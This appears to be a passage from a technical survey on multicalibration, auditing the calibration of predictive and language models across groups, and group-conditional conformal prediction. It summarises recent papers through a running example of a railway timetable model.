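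Sometimes people know which attribute matters but can't observe it in the cases they want to check. A hospital may have to predict from X-rays without knowing patients' race or sex. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, assume that a second dataset contains the attribute, though not the outcomes. A developer uses that dataset to train a proxy that guesses group membership from the input, and to measure how often the guess is wrong.

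Let *e* be the proxy's error rate over all cases and *B* the model's Brier score. Then

$$\text{error on the true group}\;\le\;\text{error on the proxy group}+\min\bigl(e,\sqrt{eB}\bigr),$$

where both group errors are mass-weighted. Replacing the true group with the proxy changes the calculation only for misclassified cases. They make up a fraction *e* of the total, and each can contribute at most 1. The square-root version takes into account how large the model's errors are, and it gives the smaller bound when *B* is below *e*.

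Bharti and colleagues withheld attributes from three datasets and computed the bound for decision trees, before and after correcting the scores on the proxy groups:

| Prediction task | Withheld attribute | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Public health insurance | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Fluid around the lungs, from X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

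In the insurance data, a column recording whether someone had given birth in the past year helped predict sex. For the X-rays, the proxies used features of the images, and the reported error rates for individual groups ranged from 2.0% for Black women to 9.2% for white patients.

These bounds are useful for large groups, but a mass-weighted error of 0.13 allows any within-group error in a group that makes up less than 13% of cases. A proxy that never identifies a question as a holiday question is wrong on 1% of cases, so *e* is 0.01, and the error on its empty group is zero. The bound is therefore 0.01, which again allows any confidence on the holidays. Guaranteeing a within-group error of at most 5 percentage points for the holidays would require a proxy that misclassifies no more than 5 cases in 10,000, even if the scores on the proxy group were perfectly calibrated.

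A proxy can help much more than this bound guarantees. Suppose the railway doesn't know the travel dates, but a proxy based on wording flags 80 of the 100 holiday questions and 80 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Its error rate is 1%, so the bound still guarantees nothing. But half of the flagged questions concern holidays, so the calibrated score for the flagged group is 0.585. The 20 holiday questions that the proxy missed get about 0.968. The average gap on holidays falls from 76 to 46 percentage points, but the score is now much too low on 80 ordinary questions. The railway would need some labelled questions with known dates to confirm this improvement.

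### Guarantees without finding the clusters

In *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (2024), Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao consider a population of several overlapping types, such as commuters, tourists and holiday travellers. Each type has its own typical features, but nobody knows in advance what the types are or who belongs to which. The obvious method, finding the clusters first and then calibrating the scores within each, takes an enormous amount of data when the clusters overlap heavily, because the boundary between them has to be found accurately.

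Dai and colleagues instead make a list that approximates every plausible way of dividing the population, and multicalibrate on all the resulting groups at once. One of the listed divisions is close to the true one, so the scores are also approximately calibrated on the true clusters, even though nobody learns which division it is. The list need not be very long. For two round clusters of equal width and size, for example, every plausible boundary is a flat cut through the feature space, so the list only has to cover those cuts.

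This makes a big difference for rare clusters. In the paper, cases arrive one at a time and the predictor learns as it goes. After *T* cases, the total calibration error for a cluster at any one score level grows as about *T*<sup>1/2</sup> with the list and *T*<sup>2/3</sup> with the two-step method, even if the clusters are well separated. For a million cases, that is 1,000 with the list and 10,000 with the two-step method, before constants and logarithms. A cluster with 1% of the cases has 10,000 members, so the list's figure averages 0.10 per member. The two-step method's figure averages 1 per member, which guarantees nothing because the error can't be larger than that.

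Which cluster a case belongs to is uncertain, so the paper counts errors in two ways. One assigns each case entirely to its most likely cluster, and the other divides it among the clusters in proportion to their likelihoods. The proportional count is better for rare clusters. For example, a phrase might be 20 times as common in holiday questions as in ordinary ones. Because holiday questions are rare, a question containing that phrase would have only a 17% chance of being about a holiday. The first method would count that question as ordinary, and if no phrase were stronger evidence, the holiday cluster would be empty.

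The result relies on strong assumptions. The clusters must have shapes from a known family, and none can be vanishingly small. Two cases with the same features must also have the same chance of a right answer, whichever cluster they come from. The timetable model violates this last assumption if passengers can ask about a holiday and an ordinary Monday in the same words.

### Mapping the errors directly

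Clusters and proxies sort the inputs without using the model's errors. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, let the errors shape the groups. They define a miscalibration field, the expected difference between outcome and score at each input:

$$\delta(x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y-f(X)\mid X=x\,].$$

Negative values mean overconfidence. Most inputs occur only once, and a single outcome says little about a probability, so the method averages over similar inputs:

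$$\hat\delta(x)=\frac{\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,(y_i-f(x_i))}{\sum_i K(x,x_i)},\qquad K(x,x_i)=e^{-\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2/\sigma^2}.$$

The weight *K* is close to 1 for nearby inputs and close to 0 for distant ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls with distance. A small network φ determines which inputs are near each other by transforming the language model's internal representation so that inputs with similar calibration errors lie close together.

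The method trains φ to maximise the average of δ̂². If a neighbourhood mixes overconfident and underconfident cases, their errors cancel and δ̂ is near zero. Separating them makes δ̂² larger. But φ could also increase δ̂² by giving every case its own neighbourhood and fitting noise, so the method penalises neighbourhoods whose weights add up to less than 20. It chooses the remaining settings by how much the correction *f* + δ̂ improves the Brier score on held-out cases. The output is an estimated error for every input, which can be used to form groups such as "overconfident by more than 5 points".

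In an artificial test with 10,000 points in three clusters, the correlation between the estimated and true fields was 0.95. The clusters had opposite errors, which cancelled out overall. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used language models' representations without φ, the averages mostly showed general overconfidence and revealed fewer local differences.

The training objective favours broad errors over rare ones. Separating the holidays from the ordinary days would raise the average of δ̂² from 0 to 0.0059. An error of less than 8 percentage points on every question, too high on half and too low on the rest, would raise it just as much. Training also penalises small neighbourhoods, and a batch of 1,024 cases would contain about ten holiday questions, half the number needed to avoid the penalty. In the language-model tests with the largest differences, the worst region contained 41% of the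 cases on average, and the paper describes such regions as "not rare edge cases". No theorem shows when φ recovers the true pattern of errors.

### How rich a class is worth having

Adding groups to the class makes errors less likely to go unnoticed and requires little extra data per group. For example, 100 yes-or-no features give about 64 million combinations of up to four conditions, but about 4,300 labelled members per group are enough to measure accuracy on all of them to within 5 percentage points.

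The main problem is that each extra condition makes a group smaller. If four independent conditions each hold for 10% of cases, all four hold together for 0.01%. Collecting 4,300 members of that group would take about 43 million random cases, so a very rich class of groups mostly adds protection for groups that are complicated but still fairly common.

A rich class also makes it easy to mistake bad luck for a pattern. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each question right and is tested on 1,000 separate groups of 100 questions, there is a 96% chance that at least one group will contain nine or more wrong answers. An engineer who then lowered the worst group's confidence score to 0.91 or below would make it less accurate, because new labelled cases from that group would again show an accuracy of about 97%.

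To check whether the search can find poorly calibrated regions by chance, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffle the outcomes and repeat the whole search. For one language model, the worst region found from shuffled outcomes had a calibration error 0.063 above the overall level on held-out cases. The region found from the real outcomes was 0.135 above it. So a large gap in a region chosen by a search is weaker evidence than the same gap in a group that someone named beforehand.

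### Learned groups and expert lists

The best argument for learning the groups is that experts can list only the failures they think of. There is also some evidence that methods lose little when the groups aren't named. Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with two methods that received a list of named groups, while MCGrad received only the features used to define them. They measured the largest ratio of calibration error to sampling noise across the named groups. MCGrad reduced this ratio by 54% on average, another boosted-tree method by 51%, and the original patching algorithm by 36%. However, these were mostly demographic groups that the recorded features described well, so the test was easier than finding an exception that the features don't mark.

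Experts have the advantage in finding rare exceptions. Someone who knows how railways work can tell that holidays matter before seeing any errors, and can add a calendar to the data. A few labelled holidays are then enough to detect the problem. The learned methods need far more cases to isolate a group this small, and none of them can recover a date that passengers never gave. An expert can also consider how much harm a wrong answer would do, which calibration error does not measure.

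So a railway should list the exceptions it already knows about and use the search to look for others. When the search turns up a suspicious region, staff can read the questions in it and try to describe what they have in common. If they can turn the description into a test, they should check it on new labelled cases before changing any scores.

An exception that has never occurred is even harder to handle. Suppose 10,000 random labelled questions include none about travel during a strike. Such questions probably make up less than 0.03% of the population sampled, but the sample contains no evidence about the model's accuracy on them. On the first strike day, the model's score will be based on similar ordinary questions, and it may well be 0.97. If the railway publishes its strike timetable in advance, staff can write questions about it and check the model's answers before anyone travels. If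 the strike is a surprise and passengers ask their usual questions, nothing in the input will show that the rule no longer applies.

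## Auditing a finished model

An outside auditor usually has a model's scores and some labelled cases, but no say in how the developer trained or corrected the model. The auditor can use these to measure the error on any group they can name, but may not be able to find the largest error in a class of groups too big to list, or to work out how far the scores are from being right in every group.

### What an outsider can establish

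An auditor can compute the standard multicalibration error directly for a list of a thousand groups. A class such as all small decision trees is too big for that, so the auditor needs an ERM oracle, the group-finding procedure described earlier.

Okoroafor proved that even a perfect oracle may not be enough to estimate multicalibration error efficiently. At a single score level, two oracle calls find the group with the largest error, one for scores that are too high and one for scores that are too low. But the standard measure of multicalibration error covers one group across all the levels, and that group may be overconfident at some and underconfident at others. The auditor therefore has to find the group and its pattern of highs and lows together, and 20 score levels allow about a million patterns. Okoroafor shows that these patterns can encode MAX-Cut, a hard problem about dividing a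 network in two. So for some classes of groups, no efficient algorithm can approximate the error closely unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomised algorithm, which few computer scientists believe.

This is true even of classes for which the oracle is fast and an efficient algorithm can learn a multicalibrated predictor. Learning can be easier than checking because the learner builds its scores in a way that guarantees a small error. It never has to measure the error of scores that somebody else chose. (Weak agnostic learning, which is equivalent to finding a badly scored group, looks at one level at a time and so avoids the problem.)

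The swap version of the error, in which the group can change from one level to the next, also splits into separate searches, taking 40 oracle calls for 20 levels. Estimating it takes about *md*/ε² labelled cases, compared with (*d* + *m*)/ε² for the standard error, where *m* is the number of levels, *d* the VC dimension of the class and ε the accuracy of the estimate. With 20 levels, *d* = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 2 billion cases for the swap error and 100 million for the standard error, ignoring constant factors. Nobody knows whether so many are necessary, since the proven minimums grow only with √(*md*) for the swap error and √*d* for the standard error.

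A small swap error guarantees a small standard error, but a large swap error is harder to interpret because it can exceed the standard error by a factor as large as the number of levels.

An auditor could also try to estimate the distance to multicalibration, which is how much the scores would have to change to become perfectly multicalibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues proved in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* that in some cases no finite sample is enough to estimate this distance. In the earlier example of coast and evening trains, the model is always right about two kinds of question and always wrong about the other two. A constant score of 0.5 is still perfectly multicalibrated for three groups (all questions, coast trains and evening trains), so its distance is 0.

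Suppose the model is right about evening coast trains 99.9% of the time instead of always. Its accuracy falls to 49.95% on coast trains and 49.975% overall, and no constant score can match both. If the scoring tool uses only the line and the time of day, the only perfectly multicalibrated scores are the true accuracies of the four kinds of question. The distance therefore rises from 0 to almost 0.5. A much smaller shortfall would raise it just as far, and no one can prove from a sample that an accuracy is exactly 100%.

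Measuring the distance separately for each group avoids the jump, because lowering the score on coast trains from 0.5 to 0.4995 fixes that group. But the largest of these distances is tiny even though the nearest perfect score is far away. Derhake and colleagues propose two equivalent measures that avoid both problems. One smooths the distance over slight changes in the true accuracies, and the other also requires calibration on intersections of groups. If evening coast trains count as a group, the constant score is about 0.5 away from perfect in both versions of the example. An auditor who lists groups should therefore also list their intersections, as long as they contain enough labelled cases.

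### Rare errors and the cost of checking

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, argues that calibration gets harder to verify as models improve. The argument concerns the ECE over all cases. Let ε now be the model's error rate and *m* the number of labelled cases, and suppose the gap between accuracy and score changes by at most *L* times any change in the score. An auditor who sorts the scores into *B* bins blurs the gap by about *L*/*B* and leaves noise of about √(ε*B*/*m*). Balancing the two gives a typical error in the measured ECE of about

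$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Wang also proves that no method does much better on randomly drawn cases. MMLU, for example, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions. For a model with an error rate of 16% and an *L* of about 1.4, Wang puts the smallest difference that MMLU can verify at 0.028 for ECE (the formula gives 0.025) and 0.006 for accuracy. So a test can be large enough to compare two models' accuracy but too small to compare their calibration.

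With a fixed number of cases, however, this floor falls as errors get rarer. Cutting the error rate from 16% to 2% halves the floor. Verification gets harder only if the tolerance shrinks along with the error rate. The table gives the number of cases the formula requires when *L* = 1.

| Error rate | Tolerance of 5 points | Tolerance of half the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1,280 | 313 |
| 4% | 320 | 5,000 |
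| 1% | 80 | 80,000 |

Which column matters depends on how the scores are used. An error of one percentage point makes little difference if staff check every answer that scores below 0.9. The same error matters a great deal if an operator has planned for one failure in 100 and the real rate is two.

The right-hand column also rests on a doubtful assumption in Wang's lower bound, that the scores are spread over a window of fixed width around 1 − ε. Scores can't exceed 1, so at an error rate of 1% the window can reach only 0.01 above its centre. If the scores all lie within about ε of the centre, the gap can vary by only about *L*ε among them, and the same balancing of bins gives (*L*ε²/*m*)<sup>1/3</sup>. A tolerance of half the error rate then takes about 8/ε cases, or 800 at an error rate of 1%, instead of 80,000. This agrees better with another of Wang's theorems, in which detecting a uniform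 shift of size ε takes about 1/ε cases. Better models still take more cases to audit to a proportional tolerance, but the number grows roughly as 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

For several groups, Wang multiplies the number of labelled images needed for one group by the number of groups. With an error rate of 5% and a tolerance of 0.02, ten groups that each make up at least 5% of patients then require 1.25 million labelled images, more than the roughly 700,000 in three large collections of chest X-rays. But each random image counts towards every group it belongs to, so about 125,000 are enough for all ten groups, apart from the logarithmic allowance for extra comparisons. If the auditor can select images by group, 6,250 per group are enough.

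Wang also claims that 77% of comparisons between three models on individual MMLU subjects are noise. That figure comes from comparing differences in accuracy with the floor for calibration. In professional law, which has 1,534 questions, the best model led by 4 percentage points in accuracy. This is well below the calibration floor of 17.5 points but above the accuracy floor of about 2.3 points.

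Wang is right that an audit needs labels. A model's scores and answers can look the same whether the answers are right or wrong, so in the worst case an estimate based on them alone is off by at least one half. Wang extends this result to judge models, which grade another model's answers, no matter how capable the judge is. But that worst case assumes the judge's verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A judge that is right 99% of the time in effect supplies labels with a 1% error rate, though someone has to check its accuracy against real outcomes, and separately on the exceptions.

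Errors are common within a rare exception group even if they are rare overall, so none of this makes the group especially hard to audit.

### Predicting the model's errors

An auditor who doesn't know which groups to check can train a loss predictor, a second model that predicts how wrong the first will be on each input. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that training a good loss predictor is closely tied to finding a multicalibration failure.

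Their argument starts from the fact that a score *p* already implies an estimate of its own error. If the answer really is right with probability *p*, its expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*). The actual squared error is

$$(Y-p)^2=p(1-p)+(1-2p)(Y-p),$$

so this built-in estimate misses by (1 − 2*p*)(*Y* − *p*), which is the ordinary error of the score times a known factor.

Let *r* be the difference between the loss predictor's estimate and the built-in one on a given input. The loss predictor's advantage *a* is the amount by which it lowers the average squared error of the estimates. Expanding the squares gives

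$$a=2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r\,(1-2p)(Y-p)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}[r^2]\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r\,(1-2p)(Y-p)\bigr].$$

An advantage of *a* therefore implies a multicalibration failure of at least *a*/2 under the weights *r*(1 − 2*p*), which pick out the badly scored cases. Conversely, if there is a failure of size *b* under weights of this form, and *r* stays between −1 and 1, then adding *b* times *r* to the built-in estimate produces a loss predictor with an advantage of at least *b*².

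The timetable model's score of 0.9623 implies an expected squared error of 0.036 on every question. The actual average is 0.741 on holidays and 0.029 on ordinary days. A loss predictor that predicts these two averages has an advantage of 0.0050. On 10,000 new cases, the standard error of that advantage is about 0.0007, so it would be easy to distinguish from zero.

As an audit, the method has four steps:

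1. Divide the labelled cases into two parts.
2. On one part, train a regression to predict the squared error from the input, the score and anything else the auditor knows.
3. On the other part, compare its predictions with *p*(1 − *p*).
4. If the regression does better, examine the cases where the two estimates differ most, describe what they have in common, and check that group on fresh labels.

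The loss predictor's inputs determine which miscalibration it can detect. If it receives only the scores, it can detect only miscalibration over all cases, so it would find nothing wrong with the timetable model. If it also receives the travel date, it can detect the miscalibration on holidays. The auditor may even have information that the developer lacked. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that has doctors' notes and medical histories that the developer of an X-ray model did not have.

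They tested the idea on credit-default and bank-marketing data, with six kinds of base model and four kinds of loss predictor. The advantage tended to be larger when the base model had a higher calibration error on its worst group. For neural networks, random forests and logistic regression, which were well calibrated overall, the advantage was negligible even within individual groups.

The method has a blind spot at a score of 0.5, where the factor 1 − 2*p* is zero. The squared error is then 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, so no loss predictor can have an advantage. In the example of coast and evening trains, the audit would therefore miss that the constant score of 0.5 is wrong by 50 points on every kind of question. Gollakota and colleagues suggest repeating the audit with several measures of loss that have blind spots at different scores.

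The audit can also miss bias in small groups. A bias of 5 percentage points on 1% of cases gives an advantage of at most 0.000025, which is too small to detect with 10,000 cases. A better regression might also detect bias that this one missed.

### The steps of an audit

Before seeing any labels, an auditor should write down which confidence score the audit covers, how to judge whether an answer is right, which groups to check and how large an error is acceptable. The tolerance should apply within each group because, as shown earlier, a mass-weighted tolerance of 0.01 allows an error of any size on the holidays.

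The labelled cases must have played no part in training the model, correcting its scores or searching for groups. When the auditor divides the data, cases that tend to fail together should stay in the same part. If the model has the wrong timetable for Easter Monday, it may get every question about that day wrong, so 738 questions about ten holidays contain much less information than 738 independent cases.

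It is hard to allow for related outcomes among cases from the same unit, such as a hospital. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of accurate predictions with cases from 150 such units. Although the method's intervals took the units into account, it raised a false alarm in 9.1% of audits, above the intended maximum of 5%.

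The auditor should also oversample rare groups, as described earlier. Choosing cases by their scores helps too. Wang shows that an auditor who chooses how many cases to label at each score level can reduce the error in the measured ECE to about √(ε/*m*). With 2,000 MMLU questions, this reduced the error to between 0.008 and 0.009 for three language models.

Checking many groups requires a correction for multiple comparisons. Dividing the permitted 5% error rate by the number of groups is safe, but it makes the margins wider than necessary if the groups overlap, because their sampling errors tend to rise and fall together. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap instead. They resample the audit data many times, record the largest scaled deviation across all groups in each resample, and use the 95th percentile of these maximums to set the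 margins for every group at once.

One example audit tested prediction ranges designed to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. The input ran from 0 to 5, and the audit covered 1,275 overlapping intervals of it. With 95% confidence, the ranges contained the true outcome at least 80.2% of the time in every interval of length 1. This is called certification because the bounds hold for all the intervals together.

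An audit can use a looser standard for flagging groups for investigation than for certifying them, limiting the expected share of flags that are false. This makes sense because a false flag leads to an unnecessary investigation, whereas a false certificate leaves people relying on bad predictions. One audit applied this standard to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. It flagged a group if there was enough evidence that the group's false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, with at most 10% of flags expected to be false.

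Smaller groups get wider margins, especially below a minimum mass, which Cherian and Candès set at 1% in the 90% example. Halving a group's size widens its margin by about 41% above that minimum, but makes it four times as wide below it. The holidays, at exactly 1%, are the smallest group to which the 41% figure applies.

Finally, the auditor should report each group's average score, accuracy, number of labelled cases and interval, and name the groups that had too few cases to test.

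### Searching for groups nobody named

An auditor can test for badly scored groups without listing them in advance. In *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023) describe a test for strong calibration, which requires scores to be right for every possible group. The auditor first trains several models on part of the audit data to predict where the scores are too low (or, in a separate test, too high). The auditor then sorts the remaining cases by predicted error, largest first, and keeps a running total of the actual errors beyond a tolerance, giving more weight to cases with larger predicted errors. If the models have found a badly scored group, the total climbs steeply and then levels off or falls. To find out how high the total could peak by chance, the auditor simulates outcomes from the scores, shifted by the tolerance, and repeats the calculation.

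Feng and colleagues used this test to audit a model that predicted death within a year from hospital records. They drew samples of 4,000 to 8,000 patients and set a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points. The test found underestimated risks in up to 100% of samples, more than five times the rate of the other methods. The underestimates were concentrated among patients under 60 with a predicted risk above 40%. The test only establishes that some badly scored group exists, so identifying the group took further analysis.

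In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) measure multicalibration error with a single number that accounts for sampling noise. For each group, they sort the cases by score, keep a running total of outcome minus score, and divide the distance between the total's highest and lowest points by the number of cases. The result, called the Kuiper statistic, equals the largest net error over any range of scores, so it doesn't depend on a choice of bins. They divide it by the group's sampling noise, multiply by the noise for the whole population, and report the largest result across groups.

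The data included 134,094 Californian households, and the models predicted whether each one had a tablet computer. On held-out households, with up to 1,000 automatically generated groups, isotonic regression reduced the noise-adjusted metric from 0.057 to 0.017. Without the adjustment, the largest group error rose from 0.41 to 0.53. But chance alone would produce an average error of about 0.2 in groups as small as those with the largest errors, so the increase is weak evidence that isotonic regression made calibration worse for any group.

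The metric can also serve as a significance test. According to *Calibration of P-values for calibration and for deviation of a subpopulation* (2022), the Kuiper statistic of a calibrated score, divided by its noise, behaves like the range of a random walk when the group is large. This ratio averages 1.6 and exceeds 2.5 about 5% of the time. When 1,000 groups are tested, the cutoff must rise to about 4.4 to keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%. The largest ratio for the Californian households after correction was 6.1, so at least one group probably still had a real error.

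Guy and colleagues point out that small groups count for less when calibration is poor overall. The error within the holiday group is 0.76, but holidays make up only 1% of cases, so they contribute 0.076 to the metric. If there were also a general error of 0.08, the metric would reflect that error and not the one on holidays. An auditor should correct large, general errors first and then measure again.

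Modenesi and colleagues look for groups in a third way. They train a random forest to predict the outcome on one part of the data, and count two cases as similar if many of its trees sort them into the same leaf. They then cluster similar cases into "pockets" and measure the average error in each pocket on separate data. Since the pockets don't depend on any model's errors, an auditor can use the same ones to compare several models.

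They applied this to synthetic records based on a health-care algorithm that had predicted patients' costs. They converted its scores into predictions of how many chronic conditions each patient had. The average error was −0.003 conditions, which was indistinguishable from zero. In one pocket, which held a third of the records, the predictions were too low by 0.78 conditions. In the other four, they were too high by 0.19 to 0.72.

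In simulations with a small planted error, this method located the affected cases better than every alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios. It did worse mainly where the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome, because the forest tends not to separate cases by such a feature. That should not be a problem for the holidays, where the outcome is whether the answer is right, because the date strongly affects that outcome.

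The minimum-data rule is a bigger obstacle. A pocket needs at least 100 cases, with at least ten right answers and ten wrong ones expected from the model's scores. At a score of 0.9623, a pocket needs 266 cases to reach ten expected errors. Overconfidence makes this requirement harder to meet, as it does with MCGrad's minimum leaf size.

### A gap that came from the estimator

*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) describes an audit of software that estimates the probability that an image of a face is fake. A preliminary version reported significant differences in calibration by gender, age and skin appearance, but these findings disappeared after a correction to the code.

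The fault was in how the code handled tied scores when calculating the ECE. It sorted the images by score and split the list into bins of equal size. Many corrected scores were identical, and the sort left tied images in the order of the data file, which listed real and fake images separately. As a result, some bins contained only real images and others only fakes.

In one case, every image had a score of 0.838 and 83.0% were fake, so the true calibration error was 0.008. But the code reported an ECE of 0.268, because a bin of real images appeared to be wrong by 0.838 and a bin of fakes by 0.162. The timetable model could have the same problem because it always gives the same score. If the file listed all the wrong answers first, its ECE with 15 bins would be about 0.07 instead of 0.

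Biswas fixed the problem by breaking ties at random. The measured error for the worst group fell from 0.115 to 0.066, and the intervals for all the differences between groups then included zero. However, the images showed only 70 different people, so the intervals were wide and the audit could not rule out a gap. For age, the worst group's error could still have been as much as 6 percentage points above the overall error.

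Auditors can catch such faults by first running their code on made-up data for which they know the correct result. For example, if every answer gets the same score, and that score equals the fraction of answers that are right, the ECE should be zero regardless of how the file is sorted.

### "No violation found" and "violation ruled out"

An audit can fail to find an error because the error is small or because there were too few cases. The interval shows which. Suppose the railway has corrected the holiday score to 0.20 and accepts an error of up to 5 percentage points, so that the true accuracy must lie between 15% and 25%:

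| Labelled holidays | Right | 95% interval for accuracy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 7% to 41% | No violation found, but none ruled out |
| 738 | 148 | 17% to 23% | Violation ruled out |
| 738 | 221 | 27% to 33% | Violation found |

The measured accuracy is 20% in both of the first two rows, but only the larger sample justifies relying on the score. Modenesi and colleagues account for this by reporting the share of all cases that are in pockets whose whole interval lies within the tolerance. Cases in untested pockets lower that share. In the health-care data, a model trained to predict illness instead of cost passed this check in every pocket of the forest, so the audit ruled out errors larger than 0.25 conditions in each one.

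Even a perfect result leaves some room for failure. If a model fails on a fraction *q* of cases, the chance of no failures in 300 independent cases is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$q=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099.$$

If an auditor checks 300 cases and finds no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A single failure would raise that limit to about 1.6%. If the auditor checks 100 groups and wants 95% confidence in all the limits together, 300 cases without a failure in each group give a limit of 2.5% per group. Lowering that limit to 1% requires 757 such cases per group.

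The limit applies only to the population the cases came from. Suppose 1% of questions are about holidays, and a model gets 80% of those wrong and all the others right. It fails on 0.8% of all questions, so a random sample of 300 has a 9% chance of containing no failures. The auditor could then correctly report that the overall failure rate is below 1%, but a passenger with a holiday question would still probably get a wrong answer. To show that the model fails on fewer than 1% of holiday questions, the auditor needs 300 cases that are all about holidays.

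The questions also have to be independent. If the 300 questions are ten rewordings each of 30 originals, and the model gets either all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the auditor effectively has only 30 cases. The limit on the failure rate is then 9.5%.

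## Prediction sets with guarantees for groups

A confidence score assigns a probability to one answer. Conformal prediction instead starts with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and outputs a set of answers built to contain the right one that often. The guarantee holds for any model, however its errors are distributed. But like ordinary calibration, it is an average over all cases, so the sets for a rare group can contain the right answer far less often.

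### From past errors to a set of answers

Suppose the timetable model answers each question with a departure time. To turn that time into a set with a permitted miss rate of α, the railway takes four steps:

1. Choose a measure of misfit (a "nonconformity score" in the literature) between a possible answer and the model's prediction. Here it is the number of minutes between the two times.
2. Compute the misfit of the true answer in each of *n* labelled cases that played no part in training the model.
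3. Sort these misfits and take the *k*th smallest as the threshold, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new question, output every answer whose misfit is at or below the threshold.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the misfit of its true answer is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. It is therefore among the *k* smallest with probability *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise this probability.

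With 10,000 past questions and α = 0.05, *k* is 9,501. The model was exactly right on 9,623 of those questions, so the threshold is zero minutes and the 95% set contains only the model's own answer. The set covers the right time on 96.23% of all questions, above the promised 95%, but on only 20% of holiday questions.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's 95% ranges for how far a drug will lower blood pressure could be wrong for every patient under 25 and still be right for 95% of patients overall, because a rate above 95% among older patients could make up the difference.

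Average coverage limits how many inputs can have low coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, proves that for any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. For 95% prediction sets and δ = 0.1, this means at least 90% of inputs have coverage of at least 50%. But the bound reaches zero at δ = α, so it allows any coverage on a group that makes up 5% of cases or less. The multicalibration bounds also weaken for small groups because they divide by group mass in the same way.

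### Why no method covers every individual

Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that if the inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees 95% coverage for each possible input under all distributions must give infinitely long intervals.

The data can't rule out an exception at any particular input. For any input and any answer, however odd, we can imagine a world in which that answer is always right within a tiny neighbourhood of the input. If one case in a million falls in the neighbourhood, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none. The method then gets the same data as in the ordinary world and outputs the same set. To be valid in the imagined world, that set must contain the odd answer about 95% of the time. This is true of every answer, so the set must usually contain them all.

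*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves a version for finite lists of answers, in which each answer must appear in the set with at least 95% probability. If the answer can be any of the 1,440 minutes in a day, the set must contain at least 1,368 of them on average. The result doesn't apply to an exact input that keeps recurring, because its past cases form their own group. It also doesn't rule out methods that assume similar inputs have similar outcomes, but a rule with a sharp exception violates that assumption.

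Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to protect only groups that make up at least some minimum share of cases. One crude way to do this is to demand more coverage overall. If the sets miss at most 0.05% of all cases, they can't miss more than 5% of any group that makes up 1% of cases. But then nearly every passenger gets a set wide enough for the worst holidays. Barber and colleagues proved that if the guarantee has to cover every possible group of that size, no method can produce much smaller sets than this crude approach.

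Prediction sets can be useful when the guarantee covers only a limited class of groups, as in multicalibration. The class must have a VC dimension well below δ*n*/(ln *n*)², where δ is now the minimum mass. For 100,000 labelled cases and a minimum mass of 1%, this expression is about 8, ignoring constant factors.

### One threshold per group, or one regression for all

The simplest fix is to take a separate quantile for each group. Vovk shows by the same ranking argument that the usual guarantee then holds within every group. With 100 labelled holidays, the railway would use the 96th smallest holiday error. If that error is 45 minutes, a holiday passenger gets the model's time plus or minus 45 minutes, while the threshold for ordinary days stays at zero.

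This works if each question belongs to only one group. For a question that belongs to several, such as one about an evening train on a holiday, Barber and colleagues use the largest threshold among its groups, which is safe but often makes the sets too wide.

Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, fit all the thresholds together. As in the regression that corrected confidence scores, each group *g* adds a constant λ<sub>*g*</sub> to the threshold of its members. The constants minimise the pinball loss, which for a threshold τ and a misfit *s* is

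$$L(\tau,s)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)(s-\tau) & \text{if } s>\tau,\\ \alpha(\tau-s) & \text{if } s\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

At α = 0.05, raising a group's threshold by one minute reduces the loss by 0.95 for each member whose true answer is still outside the set and increases it by 0.05 for each member whose answer is already inside. These changes cancel when 95% of the group is covered, so minimizing the loss gives every group 95% coverage on the data used for the fit, apart from ties.

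New cases are a harder test, because the regression can fit noise. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, include the new question in the regression. For each possible answer, they add its misfit to the data, refit the thresholds, and keep the answer if its misfit is within the new threshold. For any group *G* in a class 𝒢,

$$1-\alpha\;\le\;\text{coverage on }G\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\Pr(G)}.$$

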